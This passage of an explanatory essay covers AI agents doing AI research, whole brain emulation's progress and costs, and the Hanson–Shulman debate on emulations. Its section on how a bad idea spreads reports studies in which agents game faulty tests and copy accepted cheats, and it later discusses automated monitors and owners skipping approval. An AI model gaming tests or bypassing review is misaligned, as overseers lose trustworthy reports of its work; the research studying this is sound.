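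Drexler's best reply is that even this combination gains nothing by modifying itself, because it can build the next system, test it and compare it with the old one without changing its own code. Current practice mostly supports him, since in almost all the work AI now does on new models, the system being improved is separate from the one doing the work.

### Large teams at work

Teams of AIs already do research on a large scale. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform. It also reports METR's judgement that progress on well-specified tasks there was roughly twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI-assisted research. METR considers this estimate uncertain. The number of agents is a poor measure of labour,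 because one agent may work on an experiment all day while another looks something up and stops. Still, if progress only doubled with 30,000 agents at work, that suggests the number of agents is no longer the main limit.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, the Claude agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, did far better than two people on a problem with a clear score. That result compares agents with people, so we can learn little from it about how much the agents gained from working together.

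Agents seem better at dividing work than at cooperating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports early experiments on groups of agents, with a lot of uncertainty about how they will behave at scale. According to *Notes on patterns and problems*, a summary on LessWrong, one experiment gave 45 agents a forum to communicate on. The agents readily started subagents and gave them jobs, but they did not treat other agents as colleagues with goals of their own, and they formed no clear hierarchy. They found a task much easier if it could be split into independent parts. James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who ran the first scientific meeting for AI-led research, said in Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* that in many settings current agents do not work very well as a team.

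This may be a temporary weakness. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many such systems are ordinary models with elaborate prompts, and predicts that developers will start training models for teamwork. Much of AI research also splits easily into separate tasks. A laboratory that wants to try 500 settings for a training run needs 500 competent workers and enough chips, but the workers hardly need to communicate.

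Somebody has to check what the agents produce, however well they cooperate. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* connects Anthropic's bottleneck in human code review with Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that doesn't speed up eventually limits how fast the whole job can be done. Adding agents makes this bottleneck worse, because each one produces more for people to read. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If people still checked everything, each person would have to check the output of 100 to 1,000 workers.

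The obvious solution is to let AIs check the work. On the platform with 30,000 agents, automated monitors already examine actions before the agents carry them out, while people supervise. A large team's speed would then depend on how well AIs judge one another's work.

### How a bad idea spreads

When researchers share their work, mistakes and tricks can spread along with the good ideas. Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference. According to Frontier, one agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, others adopted the trick, and the organisers didn't read the objectors' complaints until the conference was over.

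In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the same kind of contagion in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail, so it could pass every test only by cheating. Its instructions forbade it to write code aimed at particular tests and told it to stop and explain if it could not complete the task properly.

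Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In another experiment, the agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code. The system marked code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work, although both groups had the same weights.

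Vaid then had another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna review each submission. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw a cheat in the record also cheated, nearly always after the reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

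The experiments probably exaggerate how often this would happen in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and real problems usually have an honest solution that passes. The cheating also did not always persist. In networks of 256 agents, the share who cheated rose to 30% on the first problem, but none cheated on a second. The experiments do show that agreement among thousands of agents can be almost worthless as evidence if most of them copied the same accepted mistake. For a team building a successor, a flaw in the test of which model is better would be the most damaging thing to copy, because the test decides what goes into the next generation.

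### What near-identical copies lose

Agents can also make the same mistake without copying it from anyone. *The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design* (2026) gives a clear example from outside language models. It concerns a program that searches for molecules with a required shape and runs 100 searches at once. If each search succeeds with probability p and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of W searches succeeds is

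1 − (1 − p)^W

If each search has a 20% chance of success and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 89%. The independence assumption works well on easy puzzles but badly on hard ones, where the searches arrive at the same partial designs and get stuck on the same faults. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, their chance of success would be 20%, the same as for a single search.

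The same arithmetic applies to review. If each reviewer misses a certain kind of bug 10% of the time, three independent reviewers would all miss it only once in a thousand cases. But if three copies of one model miss it because of a gap in their common training, the extra reviews don't help. The copies can't fill the gap by discussing it either, since none of them has the missing knowledge.

Researchers in a human laboratory share blind spots too, but they went to different universities, read different books and learned from different failures. A developer that copies its best model 30,000 times gets more ability per worker but loses most of this variety. The loss matters least in routine work, which the model can already do, and most on hard problems, where a laboratory would most want the extra help.

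Copies of the same model can make different mistakes. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer was the same model as the cheats it rejected, so a different job was enough to produce a different judgement. Different instructions, separate notes and assigned lines of research can also make copies behave less alike. Montparnasse similarly uses an entry rule for a shared pool of partial designs to keep the searches from converging. These measures don't add knowledge that the model lacks, but experiments can.

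A laboratory can also mix different models in a team. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A team that included it would have had at least one member likely to object. But Hu and colleagues found the opposite ranking in another setting, where an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A developer therefore can't just find one trustworthy model and fill the team with copies of it. Mixed teams are useful because nobody knows beforehand which model will fail, but including a weaker model for variety makes the team somewhat less capable.

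## What whole brain emulation requires and where it stands

Brain emulation is one of Chalmers's reasons for expecting human-level AI. It would copy a person's abilities, so nobody would have to work out how to produce them by training, but making the copy is the hard part.

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom describe the basic plan, which is to scan a brain in detail and build a software model from the scan. They think this needs little understanding of intelligence. Researchers would have to know the brain's parts, how they connect, and the rules by which each responds to the others. If researchers got all of that right, the model should behave intelligently even if nobody could explain why.

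A whole brain emulation must do more than imitate someone's behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model that learns from a person's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

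### Scanning, translating and running

Researchers start by scanning the brain. They fix dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so they can't go back for anything important the scan missed. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells very well but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly a neuron responds to a signal.

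Translation turns the images into a working model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses through which neurons pass signals to each other, and estimates how each part behaves. It sometimes splits one neuron into several or merges two into one, and people have to correct these errors by checking the images. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), checking a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more.

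Running the model requires a large computer, a simulated body, and simulated surroundings for the emulation to sense and act on. The model also has to change as a brain does, because learning alters the connections between neurons. An emulation with fixed connections might manage a short conversation, but it would forget an experiment within hours, which would make it a poor researcher.

Whole brain emulation assumes that researchers can ignore detail below some scale, an assumption Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A program can imitate a computer chip without tracking the currents inside it, because the chip's logic doesn't depend on their fine detail. In a turbulent fluid, tiny swirls affect large ones, so a simulation can't leave them out. If brains are like turbulent fluids, emulation may be infeasible. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most experts thought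 a model would need a level of detail somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. In its simplest form, it is a table of the number of synapses from each neuron to every other. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists what the table omits, including the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal crosses it, and the electrical properties of the neurons. Jakob Macke, who helped build a model of the fly's visual system, told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome shows how information could flow from one point to another, but not which route it takes.

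The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much this matters. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986, yet nobody has a good emulation of it. To find the missing values, researchers would ideally record every neuron in a living worm and adjust the model until it matched. The best recordings capture about half the neurons, and fewer when the worm can crawl, because it twists and swings its head too fast for the tracking software. The largest recordings in mice capture about a million neurons, just over 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

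A human emulation will therefore probably depend on inferring how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. There is some evidence that this can work. *Simulating the brain and body of the fruit fly*, NeurIPS's summary of a conference talk, describes the speaker's work with Macke, which predicted neural activity in a living fly's visual system from the connections in a dead fly's brain.

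Flies are a favourable case, though. Mineault notes that one fly's brain is much like another's and that its wiring drives its behaviour, whereas learning has a larger role in mammalian cortex. A person's skill at AI research is almost all learned, so it presumably depends on details that a connectome omits, such as the strength of synapses.

### What the models reproduce

Researchers now have complete maps of a female fruit fly's brain and a male's whole central nervous system. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the female map, from 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons, and the male map, published in September 2026, covers more than 166,000. The male map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

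The best-known model based on the female map, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, gives every neuron the same electrical properties. It sets the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which the team found by trial and error. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network and produced a feeding response, with firing rates reasonably close to those in real flies. The model also reproduced grooming. These results are impressive for such a crude model, and suggest that wiring alone explains a fair amount of a fly's simplest behaviour. But the team silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding, and the model doesn't reproduce flight, learning or courtship.

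In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had connected this model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video of the virtual fly stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that Eon had published the code for the brain but not for its link to the body, which was the new part.

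The link matters because a flexible enough one can produce most of the movement itself. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues described in *The digital sphinx* a network they had trained to connect a model of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. The fly walked even though worms have no legs, so realistic movement is very weak evidence that the brain model is right. This doesn't prove that Eon's link worked the same way, but outsiders couldn't rule that out without the code.

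After the male map came out, hobbyists connected it to video games. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, thinks the results show the map's practical value. Mineault looked into how several of the projects work and is less impressed. The programmer of the fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber said it works on only one track and makes little use of what it sees. Other projects train flexible software on top of the connectome, which makes the connectome largely irrelevant.

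Work on other animals is either less advanced than the fly models or uses much less complete data. Most of the entries below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons.

| Animal | Wiring mapped so far | What models reproduce | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | All of it, in about ten worms | Basic behaviour in a simulated body | Recordings of about half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, with proofreading under way | Some eye control, and responses to moving scenery | A finished connectome |
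| Fruit fly | All of it, in both sexes | Feeding, grooming and some visual responses | Learning, flight and most other behaviour |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Parts of the cortex, with much of the wiring inferred | A connectome for the other 99.8% of the brain |
| Human | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Activity in a very simplified network of full size | Real wiring for almost the entire brain |

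### Computing power

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many arithmetic operations per second emulating a human brain would need at the three levels of detail their workshop favoured. They also estimated when $1 million would buy a computer that powerful, using one price trend for supercomputers and a slower one for ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
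|---|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires, and the state of its connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also the concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

The most detailed model needs ten million times as much computing power as the simplest. Other published estimates differ even more. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸ floating-point operations per second for replicating the brain's relevant activities.

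The earliest of the 2008 dates has passed. Schons estimates that emulating a human brain, even with very simple neurons, would take about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 20,000 GPUs, the chips also used to train AI models. These would cost far more than $1 million. For a mouse brain, he estimates 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, while the 2025 report he co-wrote gives about 10¹⁴, so these figures are still rough.

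Both sources estimate that emulating a mouse brain would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and both treat storing and moving data as a tighter limit than arithmetic. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, mostly because the chips had to wait for messages from one another. The team had estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has. The experiment shows that a computer can run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but not that anyone knows the wiring and other details needed to emulate one.

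### The cost of mapping a mouse

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons, it concluded that imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. The whole project could take 17 years.

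Automation has greatly reduced the cost of proofreading. PATHFINDER, a Google tracing program, learned what real neurons look like from thousands of human-checked examples, and it rejects joins that look wrong. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's proofreading bill would fall to roughly $90–260 million. This is close to the cost of imaging, and Zanichelli and colleagues also consider the two costs comparable now.

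Imaging may get cheaper too. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to as much as twenty times its size, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. It can also show some of the molecules that electron microscopes miss, which would help fill the gaps in a connectome. E11 Bio, a non-profit, uses it to give each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels, so that software is less likely to confuse one neuron with its neighbour.

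Schons says that a mouse connectome could now cost $100 million, but elsewhere that the first would cost in the low hundreds of millions. The higher figure is easier to believe, because $100 million is only half of Wellcome's lowest estimate for imaging alone, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain with the cheaper methods. He multiplies by a thousand to estimate that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions.

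### Whether emulation or AI will come first

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the human estimate could be 20 to 50 years too early.

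An emulated AI researcher might not exist even in the late 2040s. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not have any particular person's memories or personality. Such an emulation would presumably have to learn AI research as a student does, which it could do only if its makers had got the rules of learning right.

Eon is much more optimistic and plans to emulate a mouse within two years of its fly announcement. But a large US government project aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. To meet its schedule, Eon would need to map the brain much faster or use a much looser definition of emulation.

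In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a clearer goal than AI, because nobody could measure how far away AI was. They also warned that AI might overtake emulation, which now looks likely. No one has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, while Claude, by Anthropic's own measure, already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research under human supervision.

Emulation could still come first if AI progress stopped for decades, either because governments halted it or because it needed an idea that nobody could find. Emulation might not need such an idea, since it copies a working brain without explaining how it works. Much more money would also help, as fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom caution, however, that money can easily buy more microscopes and computers but helps less when the obstacle is a lack of understanding.

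### Whether AI would speed emulation up

AI has already made proofreading much cheaper, and it could probably help infer how neurons behave from their structure, which is largely a problem of finding patterns in data. Schons still doubts that AI will shorten his timeline much. The work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them involve handling delicate tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast the slowest steps can go. It also requires practical skills that take years to learn in a laboratory.

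His argument is strongest against AI that only writes software and analyses data. AIs that matched human researchers could also design better instruments and run many more experiments at once, and some of the physical work is easy to divide. Wellcome's plan for imaging a mouse brain would take a single microscope 100 years, so a thousand microscopes could in principle finish it in five weeks. At the same rate per neuron, imaging a human brain in a year would take about 120,000 microscopes, which would be a huge industrial project but would not need a scientific breakthrough.

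Other steps cannot be sped up by adding laboratories. A chemical would still take as long to soak into tissue, and checking whether emulated mice change over a month as living mice do requires watching living mice for a month. If AI removed every other delay, these steps might add up to years instead of the decades Schons expects. But emulations that depended on AIs to do the research needed to finish them would arrive too late to start an intelligence explosion. They might still contribute to one.

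## Emulations as designers of AI

Suppose researchers solve the problems of scanning and modelling, and a laboratory can emulate the brain of a good AI researcher. The laboratory could run the emulation faster than the original brain, or run many copies at once. The emulation could try to become more intelligent by changing its own simulated brain, or it could leave its brain alone and do the original's job of designing other kinds of AI. Running the emulation faster or in many copies takes only computing power, whereas self-modification requires knowing which changes to a brain would help.

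### How fast and how many

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, gives a detailed estimate of what emulations would cost to run. Its figures deserve some caution because the author wrote the essay with the language model Claude and says that Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain much of the working behind the figures.

The author estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI. Most of them would be needed for their memory, which has to hold the state of every synapse. With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. The author uses a forecast that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. That would be enough to run 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else.

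The same 20,000 chips could run an emulation at up to about five times human speed. The program simulates the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish its calculation and exchange signals with the others before the next step begins. The calculation takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, each step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for communication. At ten times human speed, each step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone.

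Chips designed for the purpose might do better, but older discussions assume far higher speeds. In the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Carl Shulman imagined an emulation fitting a hundred years of study into eight hours, which would require it to think roughly 110,000 times as fast as a person.

### Whether emulation is an extendible method

Chalmers doubts that emulation is an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Once an emulation behaves just like the person who was scanned, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Scanning a better researcher helps, but only up to the level of the best one who volunteers.

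Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, so an emulation of an average person that thought a thousand times faster would be AI but not AI+. Emulation could still bring AI+ sooner, though some other method would have to supply the extra intelligence. Fast emulations or large groups of them might invent AI+, or researchers might find ways to modify emulated brains or learn enough from simulated brains to design something better.

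This is less of an obstacle to an intelligence explosion than it sounds. The second version of Chalmers's argument needs only a capacity that can be used to increase itself, and the amount of research a group of emulations does in a year might be such a capacity. If the group designs cheaper chips or more efficient emulation software, the laboratory can run more copies, which do more research. The group's output could rise a great deal this way without any member becoming cleverer. But the process would end when chips and software neared their limits, unless the emulations had designed a different kind of AI by then.

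### Emulations that change themselves

A person who speaks French can't say which synapses store the language, and neither could that person's emulation. The emulation could open the file that describes its brain, but it would find about 170 trillion unlabelled synapses. Its makers could not tell it how to improve itself either, because they would have copied the brain without having to understand it.

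An emulation would be easier to experiment on than a living brain, with the same advantages as an AI that studies its own weights. But Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that modifying an emulated brain would be difficult without superhuman intelligence. He called emulations "nonrecursive", since they are just people in silicon instead of carbon.

Hanson expected emulation projects to cut their running costs by several orders of magnitude fairly easily. Yudkowsky doubted that they could do this without understanding the brain, and added that any technology that could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also upgrade them. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so the early savings would come from removing the excess.

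The 2026 essay partly supports Hanson. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so if a program updates every synapse at every step, more than 99.9% of the updates occur when no signal has arrived. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives would make the whole simulation perhaps 10 to 50 times more efficient. Programmers could make this change without understanding thought, but they would not learn from it how to make a person think better.

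Crude changes to an emulation might affect how it thinks. The author points out that antidepressants, lack of sleep and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme all affect how people feel, remember or think. An emulation could imitate these effects by altering a few numbers, and could go much further by adding neurons. The author regards this sensitivity mainly as a danger, because making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention.

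Testing the changes would also be slow. The Darwin Gödel Machine could try 80 changes in about two weeks because its tests were short programming tasks. To find out whether a change had made an emulation a better researcher, a laboratory might have to watch the altered copy work for a year of subjective time. At five times human speed, this would take 73 days and, at $40,000 an hour, cost about $70 million per copy.

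A failed experiment might also leave a damaged person. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Emulations are among the clearest candidates for such consideration. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's cost-cutting experiments would involve torture and murder. Hanson answered that experimenting on a willing emulation, or on oneself, is not obviously unethical. Consent would ease the ethical problem, but the project would still need volunteers for a long series of risky operations on the brain.

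### Hanson's economy of emulations

If emulations cannot easily improve themselves, their effect depends on how many there are and who controls them. Hanson's main contribution on emulations to the 2008 debate was "Emulations Go Foom", in which he assumed that no other kind of machine intelligence existed. He expected dozens of groups to attempt emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than $1 billion. Most would fail within a decade. When one succeeded, its rivals would receive much more funding. Hanson doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead, because he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain.

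The projects would then compete to make emulations cheaper, mostly through many small improvements. One project would start selling emulations once they cost much less than the wages of some profession, because the revenue would be almost impossible to resist. Emulations would spread through the economy, and fast ones would work on better chips and emulation software. Hanson expected the economy to settle into a faster rate of growth, as it did after farming and industry arrived, and thought growth might speed up again a few years later.

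Hanson predicted a dramatic acceleration but denied that one project would keep the gains to itself, because information would leak and the leader would want customers. His estimate of the leader's advantage is less reassuring than it looks, because if the leader's researchers think ten times as fast as people, a one-year lead gives them ten years of working time.

### Shulman's reply

Shulman argued in a guest post, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", that the leading project would do better to put its emulations to work on emulation itself. His argument has roughly these premises:

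1. When an emulation becomes cheaper than an engineer, human engineers are still making substantial progress on the software.
2. The project can get enough hardware to run a workforce far larger than its human one.
3. Every improvement in the software enlarges that whole workforce, and this outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

The first premise is doubtful because the easiest savings may already have been made by then. The 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour already assumes that the software skips idle synapses and uses less precise arithmetic. Even at five times human speed, an hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The project would need another 40-fold saving to reach Shulman's starting point, though cheaper chips could provide part of it.

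Shulman expected a government to be able to run "many millions" of copies as soon as emulations cost less than skilled workers. According to the 2026 essay's forecast, the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s at the end of 2027. If better software alone brought the cost of emulations down to that level, those chips could do the work of about a million people, and a project with a tenth of them would have the equivalent of 100,000 researchers. That is far fewer than Shulman expected, but far more than the few thousand engineers he thought a billion-dollar project might employ.

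For the third premise Shulman offered a simple model. Let s be the knowledge the project has built up, measured in researcher-years, h its hardware, and e the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Since better knowledge makes the software more efficient, e depends on s, and knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

The equation doesn't quite support Shulman's view that steady doubling would require a very specific relation between e and s, and that the same relation would produce an immediate explosion with ten times the hardware. Multiplying h by ten makes everything happen ten times as fast but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. With any amount of hardware, growth is exponential if e rises in proportion to s and super-exponential if e rises faster, and the workforce stops growing if e stops rising.

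Hardware can still matter a great deal in practice, because it can turn decades of work into months. Suppose 1,000 engineers would need ten years to make some improvement. If progress sped up in proportion to the number of workers, 100,000 emulations could make it in five weeks. If the stepping-on-toes effect reduced the hundredfold gain to a tenfold one, they would need a year. But neither the engineers nor the emulations could get past a limit on how efficient the software can become.

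### Whether the leader would sell

Hanson called Shulman's argument a "basic economic confusion". He argued that when the project uses an emulation for its own research, it gives up the rent it could have charged for it, and a rival could get the same researcher by paying that rent. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its emulations wholesale while everyone else pays retail. Hanson replied that if this were a large advantage, firms would join big cooperatives to buy from one another, whereas conglomerates tend to be inefficient. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

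Hanson's point about rent is correct if emulations are for sale. If the leader keeps them, a rival can hire only human engineers, however much money it borrows. Shulman thought the leader would have good reason to wait to sell them, because selling would risk leaking the technology. He also expected governments to seize any project whose success became known.

Today's AI companies sell access to their models widely, but Anthropic deliberately limited its strongest model's abilities in advanced AI research. An emulation company could take a similar middle course by renting out emulated accountants and programmers while keeping its emulation engineers in-house. It would earn much of the revenue Hanson thought irresistible and still keep the advantage Shulman described.

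### Teams of one person

A project could also copy people whom it had chosen partly for their loyalty. Shulman argued that this would be an easy way to build a cartel of unprecedented size, because all its members would start with exactly the same aims. To stop their aims from diverging, the project could regularly replace them with saved earlier versions. Hanson was unconvinced, objecting that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. In a later paper, Shulman called such groups "superorganisms", whose related emulations would be ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

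Regularly replacing emulations with saved copies would make them worse at designing AI, even if it preserved their aims. A copy that returns to last month's saved state loses everything it has learned since, except what it wrote down. Much of a researcher's skill, such as a feel for which experiments are worth running, is hard to write down. The project would therefore have to let some copies keep their experience and accept that they might change.

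### Bostrom's second transition

Hanson set aside the possibility that emulations would design another kind of AI. Shulman asked whether Hanson could really not write a superhuman AI within a month if he could first study for a century, then split into a million copies that each thought a thousand times faster than a person. He would also have working emulated brains to experiment on. Hanson answered only that other forms of machine intelligence needed separate discussion.

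The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two transitions if emulations come before designed AI, one when emulations arrive and another when designed AI overtakes them. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's notes on part of his book *Superintelligence*, the second transition should be less explosive because emulations would already be numerous and fast compared with the new AI. The AI would probably also be easier to control, since the gap in ability between it and its overseers would be smaller.

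Whether the transition would be "less explosive" depends on whether it is measured in emulations' time or in biological humans' time. If emulations live ten times as fast as people, a transition that takes them a year takes about five weeks for everyone else. Emulations might have time to respond, but people with biological brains would have less time than if a slower world had developed the same AI. The argument also assumes many fast emulations, since a few thousand at five times human speed would hardly change how fast the rest of the world could respond.

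### Waiting for a training run

Emulations that design AI faster than people can would still have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose people need six months to design a new model and then three months to train it. Emulations working at ten times human speed would finish the design in 18 days, but the training run would still take three months, which they would experience as thirty months.

| Speed of the designers | Design | Training run | Whole cycle | Wait in the designers' own time |
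|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 5 times human | 1.2 months | 3 months | 4.2 months | 15 months |
| 10 times human | 0.6 months | 3 months | 3.6 months | 30 months |
| 100 times human | 0.06 months | 3 months | 3.06 months | 25 years |

Running the emulations at ten times human speed makes the cycle only 2.5 times as fast, and no speed could make it more than three times as fast. Going from ten to a hundred times human speed saves about 16 days per model.

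The emulations could use those thirty months to work on theory, test ideas on small models or look for ways to shorten the next run. If they cut it from three months to two, the cycle would fall to 2.6 months. Thinking ten times faster still would shorten the cycle by less. But each active emulation occupies thousands of chips that could otherwise help with training, and a paused one would not notice the wait. The laboratory might therefore do best to pause most of them until the run ended.

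### Mixed teams

In Kirgis and colleagues' tests of open-ended research, AI agents did all the engineering but failed to recognise when an approach had stopped working. If emulations of experienced researchers worked alongside AIs, the emulations could choose the questions and decide when to abandon an approach, while the AIs wrote the code and ran the experiments. A biological researcher could make the same decisions, so the emulations would be worth having only if these decisions were delaying the research.

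Emulations could also check what AIs propose, and they would be unlikely to share the blind spots common to copies of one model. Bostrom's point about smaller gaps also applies, because a reviewer who thinks at something like the AI's speed can follow more of what it does. The 2026 essay is less favorable to emulations as overseers, because researchers can already see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and because an inaccurate emulation might behave like someone who is drunk or insane.

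Emulations would find it difficult to check the work of an AI much faster than they are. Suppose an AI proposes a change every minute, and an emulation running at five times human speed needs half an hour of its own time to check one. Each check would take six real minutes, so six emulations could keep up if the changes were independent. If each change built on the last, extra reviewers would not help, because the AI would have to wait six minutes for approval after each minute of work. Its owners would be tempted to let it continue without approval.

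A human reviewer would make that AI wait half an hour each time, so using one emulation instead would make the work more than four times as fast. At $40,000 an hour, the emulation would cost about $350 million a year. That is far too expensive for ordinary work, but a company that spends billions on chips might pay it to remove its worst bottleneck. An AI that the company trusted to do the checking would be cheaper and faster, so emulated reviewers make most sense when nobody is willing to trust an AI to do it.

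### Whether emulations could compete with AI

The 2026 essay's main conclusion is that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. The 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model. The brain also evolved under severe physical limits, and much of what it does has nothing to do with abstract thought. An accurate emulation has to reproduce all of this, but AI designers can leave it out.

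The number of copies matters only if the AI can do the work. Two thousand language models that can't recognise a failing project might be worth less than one person who can. The author responds that AI at least as capable as people will almost certainly arrive before emulations. Even if it did not, emulations would have to compete with people, who on the author's figures cost 40 to 200 times less for the same work. If the price of computing halved every two years, closing that gap would take roughly eleven to fifteen years.

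Distillation could close the cost gap sooner. A laboratory would train an ordinary neural network to reproduce what the emulation does, perhaps using recordings of activity throughout the simulated brain. One estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities is 300 to 1,000 times lower than the essay's figure for an efficient simulation. If distillation achieved that full reduction, an emulated researcher would cost no more than a human one.

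The author thinks distillation might well capture how someone responds over a few seconds, but is much less sure whether it would capture how a person's thoughts and beliefs develop over months, which research depends on. A distilled emulation would also be a trained network much like other AI, except that it would have to resemble a particular person. A developer who cared only about research ability would have no reason to keep that requirement.

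### Whether half-finished emulations would help AI first

Emulation research might also speed up AI long before it produced an emulation. A LessWrong post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, argues that researchers will learn to reproduce parts of the brain's workings well before they can reproduce a whole person. For example, they might discover how neurons change during learning before they understand other parts of the brain. AI developers could use that discovery immediately. An emulation project that used machine learning to fill the gaps in its knowledge would itself build a hybrid of brain emulation and AI.

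Such a project probably could not avoid this by copying the brain without understanding it. It would have to test its methods on small pieces of brain first, and a method that could copy a whole brain could also copy a useful part of one. The post acknowledges that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to the slow progress of neuroscience.

A commenter agreed with the main argument but made an exception for mapping the brain's connections. Thousands of small projects have already studied the repeating circuits of the cortex, so a complete map would probably add little that AI developers could use. It could add much more about the few thousand distinct groups of neurons behind human drives such as loneliness and compassion, and the commenter hopes this knowledge will help researchers give AI good motives. The author replied that a map alone would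 not produce an emulation. The author was more confident that a successful project would make dangerous discoveries along the way than about which kind of research would lead to them.

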